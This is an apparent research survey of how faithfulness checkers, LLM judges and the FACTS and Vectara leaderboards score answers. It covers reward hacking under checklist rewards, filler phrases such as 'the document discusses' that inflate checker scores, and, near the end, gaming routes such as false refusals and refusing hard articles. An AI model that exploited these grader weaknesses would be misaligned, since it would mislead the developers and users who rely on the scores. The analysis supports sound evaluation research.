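With the standard reward, recall rose by 13 points, but the answers became almost four times as long and GPT-5.4 hardly ever preferred them. One question was whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then started again, covering antihistamines, decongestants and cough suppressants several times before the text broke off mid-sentence. Each new attempt could cover another checklist item, and the model could repeat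 earlier items without a penalty.

The effect was weaker on science questions, where the answers grew by two thirds and won 38.6% of comparisons. A similar effect appeared in medical consultations, where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that checklist training raised coverage by 5 points and lowered a separate score for appropriateness by 28, to less than half of its original level. Better grading doesn't solve the problem. With Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger grader, judges who had the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less correct, less concise and less relevant.

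The table also shows that adding the missing requirement to the checklist isn't enough. One version added two items to every list: each part of the answer should be necessary, and every claim should be correct. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%, presumably because two items carry little weight beside all those that reward adding more.

FORK, the reward that Ryu and colleagues propose, uses the F1 score instead, so low precision lowers the whole reward. To decide which sentences are necessary, a grader matches them to the checklist. Each item is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that help satisfy it. Four sentences recommending the same antihistamine get a quarter of a point each, while a sentence that satisfies two items on its own gets two points. Sentences that score below a threshold, which the grader sets for each answer, count as unnecessary.

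This cut the length to 3,533 characters and kept most of the gain in recall. Some of the rise in precision is expected, since precision was part of the training reward. The 68% win rate is better evidence because that judge never saw the checklist. Rewarding only a judge's overall preference produced almost as high a win rate (65.4%), but recall was 5 points lower.

FORK's grader has no source document, so it has to judge correctness from its own knowledge. It is even less reliable at judging what is necessary. When Ryu and colleagues compared its direct verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models, the correlation was 0.70 for correctness and 0.53 for necessity. Sharing out the points seems to help. In 40 answers by the untrained model, deleting the 40% of sentences that this method rated least necessary hardly lowered recall, whereas recall fell steadily when the grader chose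 which sentences to delete by direct judgment.

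## Filler phrases that raise checker scores

Most of the padding described so far raised scores legitimately, because the source supported it. But a few words that claim nothing can also raise a score, sometimes by as much as correcting an error would. Part of the gain comes from how graders combine sentence scores, and part from checkers that wrongly accept such filler.

### How three checkers reach a score

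SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck are built on entailment models, which mostly learn from pairs of short texts and can miss errors in long ones. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) describe a model that, given a whole document and a three-sentence summary, assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary. When they compared the texts one pair of sentences at a time, nothing in the document supported the summary's third sentence.

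SummaC therefore scores every pair. In this example the document has four sentences, so the result is a table with four rows, one for each source sentence, and three columns, one for each summary sentence:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
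| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A single source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence, so the simpler version of the checker keeps the highest number in each column. This gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The summary's score is their average, 0.67. If there are M source sentences and N summary sentences, and E_ij is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, the formula is

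$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le i \le M} E_{ij}$$

The highest number in a column may be a fluke, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges, and learned weights turn the counts into one number for the summary sentence. It then averages the numbers for all the summary sentences, as before.

AlignScore and MiniCheck follow the same plan with larger pieces of the source:

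| Checker | Pieces of the source | Score for one summary sentence | Score for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | Single sentences | Highest | Average |
| SummaC-Conv | Single sentences | Learned from all the scores | Average |
| AlignScore | About 350 words | Highest | Average |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | About 500 words | Highest | Left to the user, who can average |

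When a checker compares a summary with small pieces of the source, a sentence that combines two distant facts may fail against each piece. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, saw this in human-written summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. AlignScore gave the summaries an average score of only 0.36 when it compared each summary sentence with single sentences retrieved from the judgment. The average rose to 0.64 when the comparison included the two sentences on either side of each retrieved one.

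### What one easy sentence does to an average

The third sentence in the SummaC example is unsupported. Deleting it raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985. Keeping it and adding a fourth sentence that scores 0.98 raises the score to 0.75, and the error is still there. In general, if a summary has n sentences with an average score of m, adding a sentence that scores f changes the average by

$$\frac{f - m}{n + 1}$$

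The gain is largest for short summaries with low scores. For a single sentence that scores 0.3, the same addition is worth 34 points.

If the checker used the lowest sentence score instead of the average, the summary would score 0.04 however much filler the writer added. But when Laban and colleagues tried this on their benchmark of six datasets, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. Even judging each summary by its best sentence did slightly better, at 69.1%.

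The likely reason is that the lowest score is often a mistake by the checker. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one sentence in 40% of perfectly faithful ten-sentence summaries. Training a policy on the minimum would also strongly reward writing less, as with any all-or-nothing score.

*MiniCheck* tested a similar rule within single sentences, splitting each one into two to four facts and requiring all of them to pass. Balanced accuracy rose by 1.1 points for AlignScore and 0.3 for GPT-4, but fell by 1.4 for the largest MiniCheck model and 3.3 for SummaC-Conv.

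### Correcting a summary or padding it

Ramprasad and Wallace ran three kinds of test on six graders: SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, QuestEval (a question-answering metric), UniEval (a metric based on yes-or-no questions put to a language model) and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge.

They first sorted the summaries by how hard they were to grade. To do this, they trained a small neural network to predict human judgements of faithfulness from surface features alone, such as the share of word pairs and names that also appear in the source, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary is. A summary counted as easy if the network's prediction was confident and right, hard if it was confident and wrong, and in between otherwise.

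All six graders did best on the easy summaries and worst on the hard ones. Only QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply on the middle group. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that graders rely partly on the same surface cues as the small network. Some of the hard summaries may have wrong labels. The network is likely to disagree confidently with a wrong label, and a good grader would disagree with it too.

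The second, more direct test used summaries containing errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. A good grader should prefer the corrected version. GPT-4 also rewrote the faulty summaries in ways that shouldn't affect their faithfulness, for example by using synonyms, reordering sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

The added source sentence often raised SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores at least as much as the human correction did. It didn't raise QuestEval scores, but the corrections barely raised them either. Only the GPT judge consistently gave corrected summaries higher scores and was unaffected by most of the harmless edits.

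As in the bridge example, the checker correctly accepts a sentence copied from the source, and averaging then raises the summary's score.

### A fragment that outscores real summaries

For the third test, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for words that a checker would accept whatever the source was. They took each grader's top-scoring fifth of summaries and found the word pairs that were unusually common in them, such as "the document" and "document discusses". They combined these into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a full sentence asserting that the summary was faithful, with slightly different wording for each grader.

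The fragment alone scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding either phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting the errors had. The gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by small models, such as Llama-7B, and those by much stronger ones, such as GPT-4. The phrases hardly changed the GPT judge's scores, but that judge sometimes relies on its background knowledge instead of the source.

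A fragment that would fit any document should not score higher than real summaries, even though it claims nothing and so can't contradict the source. Gabriel and colleagues expect a sound metric to give an empty summary about 0 and an irrelevant one a low score.

The assertion is worse. For AlignScore it was "The summary entails the information the document discusses," which gets the relation backwards, since a document should entail its summary. Read literally, it is false of almost any summary, because summaries leave things out. AlignScore still scored this sentence 0.93 in one of the examples below.

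Ramprasad and Wallace give an example for each of the four checkers and note that they picked these by hand, so the gains are larger than usual. The last column of the table is the score that plain averaging would give.

| Checker | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim and phrase | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
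| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

MiniCheck rated the claim that water has a "structural memory" as almost certainly unsupported by the source, and nothing suggests that the fragment changed this verdict. The combined score averages the rejected claim's score with the accepted fragment's. Anyone who looked at the two scores separately would still see the problem.

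The claim in the AlignScore example gives the PlayStation 4's UK release date. Averaging explains only part of the rise in its score. If AlignScore averaged the two sentences as usual, the claim's own score must have risen from 0.33 to about 0.59, enough to move it from rejected to accepted at a threshold of 0.5. The SummaC-Conv example shows a similar jump. So besides adding a high-scoring sentence to the average, a filler phrase may sometimes change the score of the sentence next to it, though two hand-picked examples can't show how often.

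### Why a checker might accept empty text

Ramprasad and Wallace don't test what causes these errors, but earlier work on entailment models suggests some explanations. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that such models assume a text entails any sentence made from its words. Under this rule, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", which is correct, but so does "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong.

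Models can learn the word-overlap rule because it works so often. In MNLI, a large training set of sentence pairs that people labelled for entailment, 2,158 pairs fit the rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't. A model can handle those 133 pairs by treating a change in negation as a contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

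To test this, McCoy and colleagues wrote templates that produced 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which fit the rule or one of two narrower versions of it. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly always right on the pairs that fit. On the others, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, got 0% when the two sentences swapped who did what to whom. Adding pairs of this kind to the training data improved the models, so the original data were at least partly responsible for the errors.

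SummaC's entailment model was also trained on MNLI. Word overlap would explain why checkers favour text that stays close to the source, but it explains the fragment less well, because an ordinary news article contains neither "the document" nor "discusses".

A gap in the training data seems more likely. The examples that GPT-4 helped write for *MiniCheck* include claims built from every combination of a sentence's facts, but no claims without any facts. Claims with fewer facts are more often supported, so the checker may treat "the document discusses" as an extremely weak claim and accept it.

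Unlike filler phrases, negation can lower a summary's score. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a summary was reworded with a "not" but kept the same meaning. In one example, the wording changed from an author "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day to the author "did not realize" that it wasn't. A model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction would make this mistake.

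AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples from over 30 datasets, and many of the labels are wrong. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found that the training data contained machine-written "wrong" answers that were often the same as the right ones. They also found that misspelling "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze" lowered a claim's score only from 0.99 to 0.97, whereas removing the comma from "2,000 ft" lowered another claim's score from 0.98 to 0.02. Punctuation might therefore also have contributed to the jump in the PlayStation example, where the claim has a full stop only when the assertion follows it.

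### Repaired and newer checkers

Wang and colleagues cleaned AlignScore's training data, kept about a tenth of it, and added examples with altered names and numbers. The resulting checker, LIM-RA, scores the misspelled name 0.44 and the number without a comma 0.86. It averages 83.1 across four benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for AlignScore. But like AlignScore, it splits the text into sentences and averages their scores, so an easy sentence can still raise the result.

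The most thorough retest is by Mujahid and colleagues, who repeated most of the harmless edits on summaries of science-fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. Their six graders included a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, the same size as the checker in Pham and colleagues' training runs. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed under most edits, including adding an irrelevant source sentence. AlignScore was much less stable, especially on the court judgments.

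Some of this stability comes from the length of the summaries. The science-fiction summaries average 12.5 sentences and the computer science ones 43.2. Because a summary's score is an average over its sentences, adding one sentence can raise it by at most about 7 points for science fiction and 2 points for computer science. The court summaries average only 4.2 sentences, so the limit there is about 19 points. MiniCheck's small changes on the court summaries are therefore better evidence that it has improved.

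MiniCheck still gave lower scores to summaries rewritten with negations, but some of those lower scores may have been correct. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and no person checked whether they kept the original meaning. In one example that Mujahid and colleagues print, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the rewrite says that they don't, so a checker should score it lower.

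The retest didn't include filler phrases. Nobody seems to have published a test of "the document discusses" on the larger MiniCheck, so it is unclear whether newer checkers still accept the phrase.

### Whether training would find these phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that these tests may seem unfair, because no ordinary summarizer ends a summary with "The document discusses". They reply that developers present these graders as suitable for any document and any summary, which makes it hard to define an unnatural input. The words also come from real summaries that scored well, and only their position is odd.

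The objection has some force when a grader ranks models that weren't trained to score well on it, since their summaries will rarely contain such fragments. It is much weaker when the grader supplies the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors by automatic verifiers in reinforcement learning, notes that GRPO raises the probability of any answer the verifier accepts, including wrong ones.

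*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. Before GRPO training, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the policy's test answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After the policy was trained on just 320 sampled answers, the verifier accepted 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct. Acceptance rose and accuracy fell in all five runs. However, about 39% of the policy's answers were wrong but accepted before training, so training only had to make a common mistake more common. A rare filler phrase is harder to find, because the policy has to write it by chance before the reward can reinforce it.

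This is less reassuring given the number of samples. One pass through the training questions that Pham and colleagues used produces about 30,000 answers, so a filler phrase that a policy wrote in one answer out of 10,000 would appear about three times per pass.

A KL penalty would help against phrases like this, since the starting model would hardly ever write them. At the strength that Pham and colleagues used (β = 0.04), the best possible policy multiplies the odds of including a phrase by about 12 if the phrase adds 0.1 to the reward. A phrase that starts out at one in 10,000 would stay rare. But the fragment in the MiniCheck example added 0.485, which would multiply the odds by about 180,000. The penalty could therefore hold back a phrase that helps a little, but not one that greatly raises the score of a short, bad answer.

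In Pham and colleagues' experiment with a copy penalty, the policy learned a stock refusal, which is the closest thing to a filler phrase that a policy has learned. Like a filler phrase, the refusal comments on the source rather than stating a fact from it. But the policy didn't discover it unaided, because its instructions asked for a refusal when the answer was missing.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) also used GRPO with an entailment-type checker to train a system that answers medical questions from retrieved evidence. It reports reward hacking that developed in three steps, and only when the checker gave a strong training signal. It concludes that a moderate signal is probably safer. This suggests that a policy can learn to game such a checker, but it doesn't establish that the policy would use filler phrases to do so.

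There is also some evidence that rewards don't always produce filler. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for matching the topics of their sources, which could have encouraged a model to repeat topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no such repetition. They think a length penalty helped. However, the reward didn't measure faithfulness, and most length penalties would barely lower the score for adding a three-word fragment.

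The vacuity test in ASC, Pham and colleagues' method, might catch many of these phrases before they raise a score. If the checker accepts a phrase with almost every document, it will probably accept the phrase with a question too, as it did with the refusal. The test would miss a phrase that the checker accepts only alongside a long text, and a false claim whose score rises because of the filler next to it.

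## Language-model judges and public leaderboards

The filler phrases that raised trained checkers' scores hardly changed the LLM judge's scores in the same test. This makes LLM judges attractive for public leaderboards, where companies have a commercial interest in scoring well. Two well-known leaderboards rank models on faithfulness to a supplied document. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses LLM judges and disqualifies answers that don't do what the user asked. The other, run by Vectara, which sells retrieval-augmented systems, uses a trained checker and publishes each model's refusals and summary lengths next to its score.

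### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests written by people, each paired with a web document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. The requests ask for answers, summaries or rewrites based only on the document. Google published 860 requests and kept the other 859 private to protect the leaderboard's integrity.

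A judge marks a whole answer accurate if the supplied text supports every claim that needs support, and inaccurate otherwise. All-or-nothing rules like this favour short answers. A model's score from one judge is the percentage of its answers that the judge marks accurate, and its final score is the average over three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

The judges also need a rule for sentences with nothing to check. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each judge and kept the one that agreed best with human labels. The prompt they kept for Gemini and GPT-4o sorts sentences into supported, unsupported, contradictory and a fourth class for opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers, which need no evidence. The example in the prompt is "Enjoy your fruit!" at the end of an answer about apples and bananas. Because the judge doesn't average over sentences, a greeting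 like this can't make up for an error elsewhere, as it can with a checker that averages. (Claude's prompt has no such class. It tells the judge to reject anything it can't verify, which, read literally, would include the greeting.)

However, an answer containing only greetings and disclaimers would pass the grounding check, and so would one that states a single obvious fact. The check therefore needs a second stage that tests whether the answer is useful.

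### Disqualifying answers that don't help

In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter, based on a company's annual report. The answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this, but the question already implies nearly all of it. The answer names no reason, so it is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.

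To decide eligibility, each judge lists the instructions in the request, compares the answer with a baseline answer, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. An answer is disqualified only if all three judges find major issues.

Of the five answers about the bridge, this rule should remove the vacuous one, the copied one about repair costs, and probably the hedged one. The answer with the invented claim about the other seven piers is eligible but fails the grounding check. That leaves "The bridge should open again in October", which answers half the question. If even one judge rates the missing half as a minor issue, this answer scores the same as a complete one.

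The table gives the effect of disqualification on the five highest-scoring models.

| Model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |

The other four models lost between 0.4 and 1.2 points. The only change in rank was at the top, where the two Flash models swapped places. The gap between them was smaller than the margin of error both before and after.

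The changes may be small because ordinary models rarely give useless answers, but the stage also misses most of the answers it is meant to catch. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers that people had labelled for eligibility, and the published error rates imply that Claude caught 37% of the ineligible ones, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 19%. Since all three must agree to reject an answer, the stage can't catch more than 19% of the ineligible ones. Jacovi and colleagues don't say which class the error rates refer to, but on the opposite reading the judges would reject most good answers, which doesn't fit the small changes in scores. They chose this lenient rule to keep the benchmark focused on grounding while removing the worst answers.

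The judges do this step without the document because including it made their verdicts agree less with the human labels. The selected prompt contains only the request and the two answers, so a judge can recognize an obviously vague answer but can detect a missing fact only if the baseline answer includes it.

Neither stage penalizes copying. A model that repeats the right paragraph word for word has answered the request with supported text, unless the request also asks for a certain format or tone.

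### How far the first judges could be trusted

Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' grounding verdicts with human labels on 402 answers, of which only about 60 were ungrounded. A judge can therefore look accurate by approving nearly everything. With one of the rejected prompts, GPT-4o matched the human labels on 84% of the answers but accepted 98% of the ungrounded ones. The team therefore chose prompts by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers so that both classes count equally.

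Even with the chosen prompts, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the ungrounded answers, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. They wrongly rejected 17%, 11% and 5% of the grounded ones, respectively.

The judges differed a lot in strictness. Before disqualification, the nine models averaged 84% on the public requests when Gemini judged them and 68% when GPT-4o did. Averaging the three judges' scores keeps any one judge's bias from determining the result, but it doesn't remove errors they share.

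One such habit is self-preference. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers. That gap is small compared with the differences in strictness, and GPT-4o was the harshest judge even of its own answers. Still, Google runs the leaderboard, supplied one of the judges and took the first three places. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for newsrooms, warns readers to consider who is doing the measuring.

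We can partly check for self-preference by leaving out the Gemini judge and averaging the published scores from the other two. Google's Flash models still rank first and second, with 81.4% and 80.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves just ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 76.8% to 76.6%. So the Gemini judge's self-preference can't explain Google's lead, although it may have decided third place.

### What version 2 changed

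In December 2025, Google included the benchmark in a larger suite that also tests answers about images, answers from memory and answers found by web search. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the 1,719 requests and both stages in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, but replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the judges' prompt.

The judges were chosen using a new set of 320 human-labelled answers. The table gives error rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

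| Judge and prompt | Grounded answers rejected (%) | Ungrounded answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 1 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 21 | 72 |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 12 | 71 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 7 | 72 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 27 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 17 | 51 |

All three original judges missed far more of the ungrounded answers in this set than in the earlier one. The models that write the answers have improved, so their errors may be subtler, but Cheng and colleagues don't investigate the cause. With only 68 ungrounded answers, differences of a few points could be chance.

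The two GPT-5 rows show how much the results depend on the prompt. With the old prompt, GPT-5 accepted about as many ungrounded answers as GPT-4o. The new prompt more than halved that number, but GPT-5 then rejected over a quarter of the grounded answers. Most of GPT-5's improvement as a judge came from being stricter, and its macro-F1 rose by only 3 points.

Scores fell under the new judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score, at 74.2%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of developer-reported results, lists 87.8% for a preview of the same model, apparently under version 1. Scores from the two versions can't be compared.

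Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%) ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by GPT-5 (69.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%). These results are a year old and don't include the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Pro ranked fourth on grounding but led the whole suite because it did well on memory and search.

The models in second and third place are also the two judges. If each still favoured itself by about 3 points, that would raise its average by about 1.6 points, more than its lead over Gemini 3 Pro. With only two judges, each one's rating of its own answers makes up half of its score, up from a third in version 1.

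At the judges' error rates in the table, a model whose answers were always grounded would score about 78%, and one whose answers never were would score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored below that range, at 36.2% and 29.3%. Unless disqualification removed a great many of their answers, the judges' error rates must differ between models, so no simple correction can turn a score into the true share of grounded answers.

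The image benchmark in the same suite deals with omissions more directly. Annotators list the essential facts for each question, and an answer is accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions most often, in 65.1% of its answers, but covered the essential facts in only 58.8%. When Cheng and colleagues required both, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 46.9%. FACTS Grounding has no such lists, and writing them for 1,719 long documents would take a lot of work.

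### What Vectara's leaderboard measures

Vectara gives every model the same task, summarizing articles. Its checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares each summary with its article and returns a score from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5.

Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate, whereas FACTS counts an answer that ignores the request as inaccurate. Vectara separately publishes an answer rate, the share of articles a model summarized, and warns that a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles. For its chart of the 25 best models, Vectara required an answer rate of at least 95%.

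Within that limit, a model can still lower its hallucination rate by refusing articles it would get wrong. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of every 100 articles and refuses exactly 5 of those. Its rate falls to 5 in 95, or 5.3%, and it still qualifies for the chart. No model can predict its own errors that well, but even partly accurate predictions would lower the rate. An earlier version of the leaderboard prevented this by comparing models only on the 831 articles that all of them had summarized.

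Another column gives the average length of the summaries. Length matters because HHEM scores the whole summary at once, and a longer summary has more opportunities for error. On the older dataset, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 116 words and had a hallucination rate of 4.5%, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged 62 words and had a rate of 0.8%. Length can't fully explain this difference, because Claude's summaries were less than twice as long but hallucinated more than five times as often. Short summaries can also have high hallucination rates. Flan-T5-large, an old and much smaller model, averaged only 21 words and hallucinated in 18.3% of its summaries.

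The length column is for context and doesn't affect the ranking. The current prompt requires summaries to be under 20% of the article's length but sets no minimum. A model that copied just under the first fifth of every article would follow this rule.

In an FAQ reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, Vectara's maintainers agree that the metric is easy to hack and that a system that only copied sentences from the source would get a perfect score. They reply that they measure only consistency with the source, and that a model that only copied would fail at every other task. They advise against using the leaderboard as a "standalone metric". They also write that none of the ranked models was trained on their checker's output, but that this might happen one day.

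This defence is reasonable for general-purpose models, which their developers built for many other tasks, but weaker for a model built mainly for summarization. Copying also isn't quite as safe as the maintainers suggest. Zhang, Wan and Bansal found that about 5% of purely extractive summaries made claims that the source didn't entail. A checker like HHEM might well miss those cases, though, in which case a system that only copied would still get a perfect score.

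### A harder dataset and a different order

The original dataset consisted of 1,000 short documents, mostly news. By August 2025, the best models were almost impossible to tell apart on it because the top five all had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 0.9%. Vectara's own Mockingbird 2 Echo was fifth.

Later that year, Vectara introduced a private set of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, covering fields such as law, medicine and technology. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual on how a processor starts up.

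The new articles changed the models' ranking as well as their rates. On the old dataset, GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 1.4%, about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 2.9%. On the new one, Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%.

So a small, cheap model beat several of the strongest models of the time. Vectara's prompt forbids models to infer anything, which may penalize those that draw conclusions from the text, even correct ones. Stronger models may also write more ambitious summaries. We can't tell from the hallucination rate alone how much of the gap comes from these effects and how much from a real difference in care.

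Results from 2026 are similar. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists the last update as 11 May 2026 and the checker as HHEM-2.3. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reports hallucination rates for that month of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower rate, 9.8%, than both larger Claude models.

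### How many errors Vectara's checker misses

These rates depend on the checker's accuracy. Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation*, a page of its documentation, describes the HHEM score as a calibrated probability, so a summary with a score of 0.95 has a 95% chance of being free of hallucinations. The leaderboard's cut-off of 0.5 discards this information. If a model wrote 100 summaries that all scored 0.9, about ten should contain a hallucination, but the leaderboard would report a hallucination rate of zero.

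Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a table of benchmark results from March 2026, suggests that Vectara's checker flags errors very conservatively. Every answer it flagged contained a hallucination, but it caught only 26.9% of the hallucinated answers. The best method in the table, RT4CHART, caught 71.8%, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

If HHEM missed as large a share of errors on the leaderboard's articles as on RAGTruth++, Flash-Lite's rate of 3.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 12%. This is only a rough illustration because RAGTruth++ contains different texts and the table doesn't specify which version of the checker it covers. The ranking depends more on whether the checker misses the same share of every model's errors. A model with subtle errors will look better than one with the same number of obvious errors.

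Vectara also helped build FaithBench, a 2024 benchmark of summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. Human experts labelled the summaries "consistent", "hallucinated", "benign" (for additions a reader would accept, such as common knowledge) or "questionable" (for cases on which reasonable people might differ). Even the best detectors were right only about half the time. Choosing summaries this way was bound to produce low scores, because when two detectors disagree about a summary, one of them has to be wrong. FaithBench shows that detectors struggle with borderline cases, but it doesn't measure how often such cases come up.

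*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, an LLM judge that reads several other models' responses to the same source, with the errors that people marked in them, before it grades a new response. These examples show the judge where models tend to go wrong with that text. Tamber and colleagues report that FaithJudge is more effective than the original leaderboard's method. Because people have to label responses to each source first, it suits a fixed benchmark much better than a stream of new documents.

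### What LLM judges bring from their training

An LLM judge has also learned more about the world than a small trained checker. When Ramprasad and Wallace altered facts in the source to contradict what GPT-4o-mini had learned, the model preferred the unsupported summary in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source agreed with what it had learned.

A rate of 3% is low, but it is about 15 times the normal rate, and the errors occur where a grader matters most. People supply a document largely because it contains information the model lacks or gets wrong, such as a new price or a changed rule. If the model gives the old price from memory, a judge with the same memory is likely to accept it. FACTS tries to limit this by telling its judges to use world knowledge only when it is "truly trivial", but its published tests don't measure whether the instruction works.

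Missed errors are a much bigger problem, as the judges on FACTS accepted between a third and a half of the ungrounded answers even after the changes in version 2. Part of the difficulty is that a single unsupported detail makes a long answer ungrounded, and to find it the judge has to compare perhaps twenty sentences with a document of thousands of words. Gemma-4-31B did better on a smaller task, with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 when Pham and colleagues used it to check single sentences against five passages. On the FACTS test set, the same measure works out at 0.70 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The texts and the human labels differ too, so this comparison doesn't prove that splitting an answer into sentences would close the gap. When Jacovi and colleagues had the judges check single spans of an answer in separate calls, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did worse than with a prompt that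 labelled all the sentences at once.

### Judges as training rewards

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than on a leaderboard, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. On the FACTS test set, GPT-5 with the new prompt accepts 73% of grounded answers and 32% of ungrounded ones. If its verdict were the reward, a grounded answer would earn about 0.4 more on average, so training would initially favour grounded answers. But 32% is an average over many kinds of error. If the policy found a kind of ungrounded answer that the judge accepted 90% of the time, that answer would earn more than a typical grounded one.

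There is little direct evidence on LLM judges as groundedness rewards. BALTO's training relied on a language model's verdicts and removed nearly all unsupported claims. The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policies gained undeserved credit from GPT-4o-mini, but that grader worked from checklists and had no source document.

Cost is one reason for the lack of experiments, since a training run needs so many verdicts. Many developers therefore train on a small checker and keep the LLM judge for evaluation, which also prevents the policy from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

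Public leaderboards make it easy to give up this separation. Google has published the original FACTS prompts and half of the requests, and anyone can pay to use the judges. Vectara offers a free version of HHEM, although its leaderboard uses a commercial one. A developer could train a model against either grader and then submit it to the corresponding leaderboard. The private requests and articles would keep the model from memorizing answers, but not from learning what kind of answer the grader scores highly.

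One possible way to game FACTS is a false refusal, in which the response says the document doesn't contain the requested information when it does. The grounding judge might treat this statement as a disclaimer, which needs no support. It has the document, so it could catch the error if it checks the refusal as a claim. The eligibility judges don't have the document, so they can only guess from the baseline answer whether the refusal is justified, and the response stays eligible if even one of them accepts it.
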